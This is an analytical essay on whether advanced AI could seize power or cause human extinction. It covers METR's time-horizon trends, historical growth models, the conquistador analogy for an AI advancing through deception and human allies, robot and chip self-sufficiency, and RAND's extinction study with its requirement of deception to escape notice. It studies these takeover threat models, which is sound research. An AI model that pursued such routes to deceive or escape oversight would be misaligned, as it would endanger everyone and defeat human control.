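METR takes tasks that people have timed themselves doing and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Unlike a percentage score, this length has no upper limit. METR used to estimate that it doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, calculated that the pace had risen to about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

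That slowdown had not arrived by 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would take about 20 months to go from tasks of a working week to tasks of a working year.

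Steady doubling produces dramatic growth, but it has no turning point. On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve looks flat at first and very steep near the end, wherever the graph ends. On a scale where each step is a doubling, the same curve is a straight line. The only real bend in METR's trend is where the doubling time shortens from about seven months to under four.

The choice of tasks may explain some of that bend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs little extra skill to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, but far more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. As models pass through the 2-to-30-minute range, the trend will appear to speed up even if their skill is rising steadily. This effect can't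 account for the later growth from half an hour to a week.

ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he treated uncertainty about the human times. But a systematic error in those times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated pace of improvement is therefore more reliable than the claim that AI can do a week's work.

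Task lengths measured in actual work are much shorter than those extrapolated from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolated estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

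The gap probably has something to do with judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. AI companies can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Gaining power over people is more like designing a good test, since nobody can check each step automatically and a mistake may not show for months. That is a reason to expect models to gain this ability later than the ability to write software, but they may still gain it.

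All of these tasks begin and end inside a computer. While the best Tier 4 score rose from 5% to 97.6%, the world economy kept growing by a few per cent a year, so far without a similar jump. AI's real-world power may still catch up with its ability, because companies take time to adopt new tools.

### Humans and chimpanzees

People who expect greater ability to bring greater power usually compare humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI might cross a threshold like the one that separated humans from the other animals. But their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us, whether quickly or slowly.

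The comparison shows that a difference between minds can matter more than physical strength. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, and they would never have developed a steel industry, however long they had. But people with brains about as large as ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and nobody farmed for about 96% of them. Industry has existed for less than a thousandth of that time. If intelligence alone produced that kind of power, output would have risen sharply when brains of that size appeared.

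Human brains were necessary for the sharp upturn in growth, but they don't fully explain it. Language let people pass on what they learned. The economist David Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that a person can share a new idea, while a virus particle can't transmit a useful mutation to other particles around the world. Farming fed larger populations, which had more ideas. Writing preserved those ideas, markets and laws let strangers cooperate, and coal gave each worker far more energy than a human body can supply. In an online discussion, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one participant observes that a person raised by chimpanzees would have much less influence over the world despite having a human brain.

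Defenders have a good reply that does not depend on output. Most of the large animals in Australia and the Americas died out after Stone Age people arrived, though researchers still argue about how much of this the climate caused. If hunters caused most of it, people wiped out other species with spears and fire tens of thousands of years before they had any industry, so an intelligent enough hunter could evidently do a great deal with simple tools. However, the hunters had hands to make and throw the spears, and the animals could not study them or organise a defence.

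### Ten thousand years of output

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, found in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) that three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fitted two million years of world output well. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each new period's growth was about a hundred times faster than the last. He wrote that this "weakly suggests" another such period within the next century, in which output would double in days instead of years. At 3.5% a year, output doubles about every 20 years, so growth a hundred times faster would double it about every ten weeks.

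Three periods contain only two transitions, too few to show how often such changes happen or what causes them. The early figures are also very uncertain. Nobody has direct records of what hunters produced, so Hanson started from a series in which the economist Brad De Long had joined standard estimates of output to older estimates of population. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, says growth has undisputedly been fastest in the last 200 years, but leaves open whether it accelerated continuously or changed from one mode to another.

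Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, tried the continuous version. His model allows for random shocks, but its central idea is that a larger economy grows at a faster rate. If *Y* is world output,

(1/*Y*) × d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^*b*.

When *b* is 0, the growth rate is constant and output rises exponentially. When *b* is above 0, each doubling takes 2^(−*b*) times as long as the one before, much as in AI research when *r* is above 1. If *b* is 0.5 and the next doubling takes 20 years, the infinitely many doublings after it would all fit into the following 48 years. Output would be infinite by the end of that period, so this equation, like Bostrom's, has to fail before then.

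*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the technical paper behind the essay, discusses how to interpret the prediction of infinite output and concludes that the credible range of future paths is wide. Roodman thinks collapse is possible as well as explosion. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the fitted model gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, which would double output about every two years and eight months.

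Growth over the last century and a half fits this law badly. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world growth accelerated over 10,000 years, but income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, and output grew mainly because the population did. More food meant more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children.

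In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer showed that larger populations had grown faster for most of the past million years. The pattern fitted well until a couple of centuries ago. Its failure since then is, according to a comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything." A long history of acceleration is therefore weak evidence that acceleration will continue, unless its cause is still at work.

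AI might restart this feedback loop. Extra output could buy chips, the chips could run more AI workers, and the workers could produce more ideas and more output, without the 20-year wait for a child to grow up. This is a serious argument that growth could speed up, provided that machines can do the physical work too. But the argument rests on how the loop works, and it would be just as strong without Roodman's curve.

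Even explosive growth in total world output would not determine who held power. The inventors of the steam engine raised output enormously without ruling anyone. Magnus Vinding notes in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even the most capable companies make up a tiny part of the world economy and depend entirely on the rest of it. However, the countries that industrialised first did come to rule much of the world during the following century, using ships, rifles and railways. An AI would have to share in an industrial boom to have a chance of gaining comparable means from it.

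### What copying would change

Human culture took so long to accumulate partly because people pass it on slowly. The daughter of a great physicist has to learn arithmetic from the beginning. An AI company can copy a trained model in hours, and every copy starts with everything the original had learned. If one copy learns something useful, engineers can train the others on it. The participant who imagined a childhood among chimpanzees also points out that a language model has been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

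This convincingly answers anyone who expects AI to need thousands of years, as humans did. We can't use the long delay in human history to estimate how long AI would take to absorb what people already know or to spread its own discoveries.

Being able to copy itself helps an AI less with the other causes of the bend in the growth curve, because copying doesn't provide coal or courts that would enforce the AI's contracts. Copying gives an AI a large advantage over a single person, but a much smaller one over a society that uses the same kind of AI and already owns the physical resources.

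### Mexico and Peru

An AI without physical means might still persuade people to use theirs on its behalf. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, looked for precedents in a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts. He was answering people who thought an AI could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and conquered an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor and ruled through him. Kokotajlo adds Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannon.

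Kokotajlo doubts that technology was the whole explanation. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and good training would probably not have conquered Mexico on their own. He guesses that the invaders were also more skilled in strategy and diplomacy because of their experience in earlier conquests. They knew when they could break a promise, for example, and their opponents often misjudged them. An AI with a comparable advantage over us would not need miraculous weapons.

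Readers objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease, which Charles Mann's *1493* and Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* both emphasise. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, which killed the new Aztec emperor, Cuitláhuac, in 1520, less than three months into his reign. Pizarro arrived in Peru during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had entered the capital and taken its ruler hostage, that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that it did not help Albuquerque in Asia. Kokotajlo later read three histories of the period and stood by his conclusions.

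His reply shows that disease was not the only cause, but it doesn't justify inferring superior intellect. An epidemic that kills leaders and leaves armies in disorder makes a small invader far more dangerous, and no Spaniard planned the epidemics or understood how they worked. Albuquerque is a clearer example, but he held ports with the help of excellent ships, which is much less than conquering an empire.

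Local allies matter even more. At the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had its own reasons to hate the Aztecs. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the discussion of a talk by Kokotajlo cites the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* for the point that Mexico's peoples were hostile to one another and sought allies against their rivals and the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans saw the war as their own and the Spaniards as useful recruits, at least until the Spaniards broke the treaties.

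Kokotajlo agrees about the allies and builds his argument on them. He calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", with each victory bringing more allies for the next. In his AI takeover scenario, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge. This explains how an AI without a body could cause physical harm better than robots or new inventions do, because the physical means would belong to human factions that already wanted to fight.

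Successful conquerors are also easier to remember than failed ones. Kokotajlo estimates that between six and twelve other parties explored the Americas, found little and died. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four of them reached Mexico alive. His men had much the same weapons and background as Cortés's, but Florida had no emperor to capture and no empire whose subjects were ready to revolt. How far a small force could get depended heavily on the society it attacked.

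Modern societies have many divisions that an AI could exploit, and someone who wants to win an election or a war may accept help without considering the consequences. Unlike the Aztecs, these societies have been warned, by Jacob Coxon among others. But a general warning is little help to a politician who doesn't know that a trusted adviser is taking advice or orders from a hostile AI.

The conquests were a disaster for the conquered peoples, and they are good precedents for disempowerment but poor ones for extinction. The Spaniards wanted labour and tribute, so they had a reason to keep their subjects alive, and millions of people still speak Nahuatl and Quechua. The loss of control was also slow in places. Spain did not complete its dominance of Peru until 1572.

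Cortés and Pizarro show that an invader can start with a tiny share of a region's soldiers and wealth and still end up ruling it, so an AI would not need more resources than humanity to become dangerous. But they arrived with swords, horses and the ability to take a ruler hostage in person. Every conqueror in the historical record began with at least a body and some followers, so the record contains no example of a mind that started with no physical means and had to acquire them.

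## Whether machines could build and maintain themselves without people

The Spaniards in Mexico and Peru needed living subjects to grow their food and mine their silver. An AI that took over the modern world would need people at least as much until it became self-sufficient, because if it killed them all, no one would be left to maintain it.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. A post by AI Impacts observes that people could lose this way without the AI winning. If everyone died tomorrow, nobody would run the power stations or make and install replacement parts. The chips in a data centre last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key firms at each step, and much of what their engineers know isn't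 written down.

An AI could probably keep running for longer than a chip lasts. If it needed only a hundredth of the world's chips, it could keep the rest as spares. A commenter on the post complained that it misses partial remedies like this because it contains no attempt to solve the problem from the AI's side. Electricity would be a more urgent problem, since a coal plant that gets no deliveries burns through its stockpile within months, and a storm can bring down a power line on any day.

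AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might be able to learn all the necessary jobs, but argues that it would have to practise them first or else bet its existence on skills it had never used. Robots with excellent hands would not be enough, since most people have excellent hands and still need years to learn a trade. Practice on this scale would also be hard to hide, because people should find it much easier to tell whether an AI is running a chip factory than whether it is lying about its goals. The AI could instead force or persuade the existing workers to carry on until it could replace them, but it would then have to control a great many people in many countries.

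### How many people AI needs

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population as a group of AI systems that, together with the machinery supporting them, could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. On hardware like today's, robots would have to mine quartz pure enough for chips, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips, and build the data centers and power stations to run them. They would also have to repair all of this, find substitutes when a material ran short, and prepare for rare disasters such as the solar storms that damage power grids. Even an AI clever enough to do all this might not have the robots in place to do it. If people were maintaining the power stations when they died, the AI would have to get robots there before the grid failed.

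*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI without robots might kill everyone and itself, or might rule over living people. To outlast humanity, it would need machines that work without human help, and the essay names chip factories as the main difficulty.

Modern industry is further from running without people than it looks. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that taking the people out of any major industry would still cut its output to zero. We have far better farm machinery than people had in the year 1000, but if nobody could farm, the machines would sit idle and we would starve just as our ancestors would have. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just barely keep an industry going by themselves. An AI that wanted to survive without people would need adequacy in every industry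 that supports it, though the machines could be much less efficient than people.

Nobody has counted the people AI relies on now. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra guesses tens of millions. She wants someone to track the number as it falls, because an AI that needed only a few thousand or a few hundred people might manage with those it could coerce or who chose to side with it.

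Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, thinks an AI would need far more than a thousand people, and he doubts the number will fall that low for a long time. He can imagine an AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as they are told, though he hopes they would refuse. Somebody has to climb telephone poles and move through crawl spaces to connect cables, and if a mineral comes from a particular mine in Chile, somebody has to be there. A robot may do 99% of such a job and still need a person nearby for the rest.

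Lee's example shows why the share of work that is automated is a poor measure of whether machines could manage without people. If people did 1% of every essential job and then died, output would soon stop rather than fall by 1%.

Lee also imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a specific machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, since automating the work is profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Her point about profit is convincing for chip factories, which already struggle to meet demand, but less convincing for the thousands of more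 ordinary businesses that supply them, where she expects general-purpose robots to fill the gaps. An AI could reasonably learn those jobs by trial and error while people were alive to keep the power running, but it would be risky to do so after they had died.

### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all of this work, they could also make more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect this process to begin with AI directing people in physical work, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and automated factories would build more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology, such an economy could copy itself about once a year. Eventually, they expect molecule-sized machines that copy themselves within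 days or weeks. That final stage depends on the nanotechnology that Drexler and Smalley argued over, but robot factories do not, and they would be enough for self-sufficiency.

Growing from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or five years at two. Most of the growth comes late. In the ten-year case, there would be 32 million robots after five years and 512 million after nine.

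Whether one doubling a year is realistic depends on how much machinery it takes to make machinery. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates this from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a method that goes back to the economist Wassily Leontief and the mathematician John von Neumann.

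Let *x* be the list of what every industry produces in a year. Industries use up some of this output in making other goods (*Ax*), and some of it replaces worn-out buildings and machines (*Dx*). The rest becomes new buildings and machines. If producing *x* takes a stock of capital *Bx*, and the economy grows at a rate *g*, it must add *gBx* to that stock each year. When nobody consumes anything,

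*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*,

and solving for *g* gives the fastest rate at which the economy can keep copying itself. With only one industry, the equation becomes

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *b*.

Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 6 cents of replacement equipment, and a dollar of yearly capacity takes 75 cents of capital. Then *g* is 0.44/0.75, or about 0.59 a year, and output doubles every ln 2/0.59 years, or about 14 months.

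Binder's answer for the real tables is similar. The fuller version of his calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds one complication at a time to an economy whose factories run around the clock, as they might in wartime:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
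| Mining and energy get more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment and buildings take time to become useful | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots hardly matters, because they would be a small part of what the economy had to build. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the 11 months in the second row would become about 18. A hostile AI would have no reason to make consumer goods for people it meant to kill, so the last row would not apply to it.

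These doubling times apply to an economy already reorganized for growth, in which machinery has risen from about 1% of output to 17% and construction from about 5% to 20%. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's economy. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

He also assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could operate robots equally well. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, which he takes as evidence that machines under competent control can do skilled work. Lee is less sure that the machines are good enough. Robots dance well but have difficulty picking something up without crushing it, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is a poor replacement for a human body that lasts decades. Binder's calculation doesn't settle this disagreement,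 because it assumes an economy can be fully automated and estimates how fast it could then grow.

Binder points out that workers freed from all the other jobs could do the ones that are hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That is a good answer to economists who doubt that growth could be so fast, but such an economy would depend on people as completely as today's does, however large it became. An industrial explosion could therefore begin, and go on for years, before an AI could do without people.

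### Energy, ore, chips and gears

Oil is the only raw material in Binder's model that would run truly short. Building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Running everything on electricity would lengthen the second row's doubling time from 11 months to about 18 with solar panels and batteries, or about 17 with nuclear power. The solar figure is too optimistic because it allows for only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was far too little after a reader objected.

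Declining ore quality is a smaller problem. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so it could become two or three times as expensive without slowing growth much.

Chip factories are more contentious. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that they could be the main bottleneck, by the fourth doubling if not the first, because they are extremely complex and take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to hold everything else back, but he conceded that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger category. A missing part can stop an assembly line even if it is a tiny fraction of the total cost, as carmakers found when they ran short of cheap chips in 2021.

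*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by someone whose job is to reduce defects in chip production, cites an industry projection that capacity for the most advanced chips will grow by 14% a year. At that rate, capacity would double about every five years, and ten doublings would take more than half a century. The projection assumes that people run the business, and AI could help them plan and trace defects. But raising growth from 14% to 100% a year would take much more than that, including building the factories and the machines that go in them.

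The supply of parts also limits robot production. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compares the parts list of a humanoid robot with the world's output of each part. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but reducers are scarce. These precision gears turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. The world's yearly output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids if none went to other uses. However, reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think a rush of demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

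Factories also take time to build. A robot factory might take six to nine months in China with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take around 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Urgency can speed up production, as it did in the Second World War, when American fighter production went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling each year. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

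### Three months to make a chip

In July 2026, George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, drew on his own experience to raise the problem of manufacturing delays. His company, comma, makes a driver-assistance device about as complex as a mobile phone. His post, *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, replies to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario includes a picture of a data centre in the ocean, and Hotz asks whether anyone had considered the barnacles that would grow on it.

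He writes that he believed in a sudden AI takeoff until he "actually tried to do things". Suppliers send the wrong part. A component fails after 20 minutes for no obvious reason, or a chip warps in the oven that solders it to the board. Cheap shipping from China takes three weeks by sea, and intelligence can't speed up the boat. A chip takes three months to manufacture in a factory where people are "barely in the loop", so replacing them with something smarter would save very little time.

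Chips do take three months to make, but this limits growth less than Hotz implies, because a factory starts new chips every day while earlier ones are still in production. If output doubled every year, the factory would have to start about 19% more chips each day than it finished (2^0.25 is 1.19), which is a minor difficulty. Doubling every three months would be much harder, because the factory would have to start two chips for every one it finished. In Binder's model, long delays slow growth without stopping it. If new buildings took an average of two years to become useful, the 11-month doubling time would increase to about 17 months.

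The three months matter more when a design is wrong, because an engineer, human or superintelligent, who has to see a finished chip before correcting the next one gets about four attempts a year. Hotz's stories about wrong parts and warped chips mostly describe this kind of delay. Binder's figures already include the waste in established industries, since the tables record what businesses bought, including the parts they threw away. They can't include the resources needed to learn to make something new, such as a robot hand that works for ten years. Hotz's experience is therefore good evidence against an AI building an unfamiliar industry in a few weeks, but weaker evidence against one spending ten years copying factories people already know how to build. He thinks machines, or a hybrid of machines and people, will probably succeed humanity in the long run, so he objects mainly to the speed.

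### From five million robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, bringing the total to five million. That is slightly more than double the number seven years earlier, and ten doublings at that pace would take about 70 years. IFR expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, which is steady growth with no sign yet of explosive growth. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) gives a world average of 152 robots for every 10,000 factory employees. South Korea has the highest ratio, at 1,066, which is still about nine workers for each robot.

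Most of these machines are arms fixed in place that repeat a programmed movement, and would be little use for mending a power line. Humanoids are closer to what an AI would need. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. But most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because they could not yet do much useful work. It is also far easier to double output from a few thousand than from a few million. If humanoids became really useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people would still run the factories, and they leave out any help from the robots.

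Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he allows a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He bases this on having watched robots that worked well spread slowly. He once wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, their maker had grown a great deal, but the robots were still not everywhere. Cotra thinks robots mostly lack good brains, which AI companies are improving quickly, whereas Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough.

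Both would change their minds if the number, cost and reliability of humanoid robots changed faster or slower than they expect. Their estimates are informed guesses. The most useful data would be how many people each part of the AI supply chain needs and how quickly that number is falling, but neither has it. Even on Cotra's forecast, an AI that became superintelligent next year would probably spend several years unable to survive without people.

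### Who would object to the factories

Those years protect people only from an AI that wants to survive. AI Impacts argues that an AI without long-term goals might not care about surviving, but would also have less reason to gather resources and kill everyone. This is only partly reassuring, because people do sometimes commit murder-suicide, and an AI might have a goal that it could complete in a single act. An AI that wanted to survive might also underestimate how much it still needed people, and so kill them even though it could not survive without them.

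An AI's dependence on people offers much less protection against the other outcomes. An AI could cause a catastrophe while sparing the people who keep its data centres running, and Cotra thinks AI could plausibly rule the world while relying on people for important physical tasks.

During a long build-up, people could at least not overlook 32 million new robots, or the mines, power lines and factories that went with them. If an AI tried to build all this against their wishes, they would have years to bomb it or cut off its electricity.

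But people would probably want the factories. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, they would go to a neighbouring state, and if the United States gave them up, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including four times the weapons. In *AI 2027*, too, people support much of the build-up. People could still refuse the factories, as Jedlička would point out, but they would be giving up something that was making them rich.

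If people welcomed this, the AI could practise running chip factories as openly as it could experiment in a drug company's laboratories. Inspectors could count every robot and still not be able to tell whether the AI in charge was misaligned, since an obedient AI and a hostile one would build much the same factories. As a precaution, people might keep some essential jobs for themselves so that the AI still depended on them. But once machines did those jobs better, a country would give up output with each job it kept for people, while its rivals would not.

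## Published extinction scenarios and the RAND study

An extinction scenario sets out in order how an AI could use hired people, experiments, chip factories and robots, so that readers can see who builds the factories, what the AI does in the meantime and when people lose the chance to interfere. The best-known examples are *AI 2027* and the story of Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers at RAND worked backwards, starting from the death of every human and asking what an AI would need to cause it.

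### What a scenario can show

A careful scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, meaning that each step could follow from the ones before it. One coherent route is enough to refute a critic who says that no route exists, but that route can still be very unlikely.

The probability of a whole chain is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second if the first has happened, and so on:

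*P*(all steps) = *P*(1) × *P*(2 | 1) × *P*(3 | 1, 2) × …

Suppose each step has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked. The chance of completing the plan then falls quickly as the plan gets longer. Now suppose the AI has two independent ways to do every step, each with an 80% chance, so that any given step fails only 4% of the time. The same plans look much better:

| Steps in the plan | One way to do each step | Two ways to do each step |
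|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 82% |
| 10 | 11% | 66% |
| 20 | 1% | 44% |

Switching methods partway helps far more than having a spare plan. A second, entirely separate ten-step plan would raise the chance of success from 11% to only about 20%, because each plan could still fail at any step. The right-hand column overstates the AI's chances, though, because second attempts are rarely independent. For example, an official who refuses a bribe may report it, which would put the next official on guard.

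Readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail, although adding conditions can't make it more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries then to suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the invasion was an extra condition.

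Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also mislead sceptics. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2%, and he won the nomination the next year. A candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster assumed, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be above 50%. Yudkowsky calls the failure to make this adjustment the multiple-stage fallacy. Similarly, an AI that had already deceived its makers for a year would probably be able to deceive a regulator, but its success at deception would be very little evidence about how fast factories can double their output.

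A scenario can be worth writing even if it is improbable. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five futures, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test a policy against all of them. The AI Futures Project aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, a more ambitious goal. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but still calls the task impossible. The scenario is specific because the group thought much of the project's value would be lost if they merely asserted that a very intelligent system would find a way to win.

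### RAND's three threats

In May 2025 three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He considers pandemics and nuclear war more real concerns than AI doom. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation did not count unless every human died.

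They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

The RAND researchers considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war: a government puts AI into its chain of command, an AI deceives the people who can order a launch, or an AI takes control of the weapons itself. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI used every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed.

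The RAND researchers were less sure about pathogens. They could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, and they could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. Vermeer's article goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle for the AI would be communities that cut themselves off once they knew what was happening.

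The team concluded that people would survive an acceleration of ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But an actor with enough industrial capacity could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable by deliberately heating it, which the team called "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that AI's role in this is unclear. The actor would have to manufacture chemicals on a very large scale and hide both the purpose and the effects.

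Of the three threats it examined, the team dismissed one, left one open and accepted one in principle. These findings are less comforting than the magazine made them sound when it presented them as fairly good news, under the line that a little maths shows it "wouldn't be that easy". Examining three threats also couldn't have confirmed the team's hypothesis, because the hypothesis covers every scenario anyone could describe.

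However, the possible counterexample suggests only that someone with enough factories and secrecy could end human life. It leaves open how an AI would get either.

### RAND's four requirements

The most useful part of the study is a list of what an AI would need in any of the three cases:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to connect itself to important cyber-physical systems, which are machines and infrastructure that computers control;
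3. a way to keep itself running once nobody is left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion and deception to get people's help and escape their notice.

The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

The requirement about machinery restates the third premise of the argument for catastrophe in more technical language. It may become easier to meet. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". For that to happen, companies would first have to sell the robots, and the robots would have to be more capable than they are today.

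RAND's reason for including survival without maintainers strengthens the objection that AI depends on people. Even an AI that didn't care what happened to it afterwards would have to keep operating after society had collapsed in order to find the last survivors, and by then nobody would be repairing the power lines. Dependence on people therefore gives some protection even against such an AI. The protection is limited, because the AI would need to last only until it had killed everyone, whereas Cotra's self-sufficient population has to keep itself going indefinitely.

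The requirement of intent is harder to accept as a general rule. Vermeer and his colleagues found extinction implausible in their three cases unless somebody was trying to cause it. RAND did not examine the case Yudkowsky and Soares expect, in which people die because an AI consumes the Earth's resources for some other purpose. An AI with enough industry to do that could kill everyone without intending to, but it would need far more machinery than an AI that attacked people directly.

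### Counting the survivors

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

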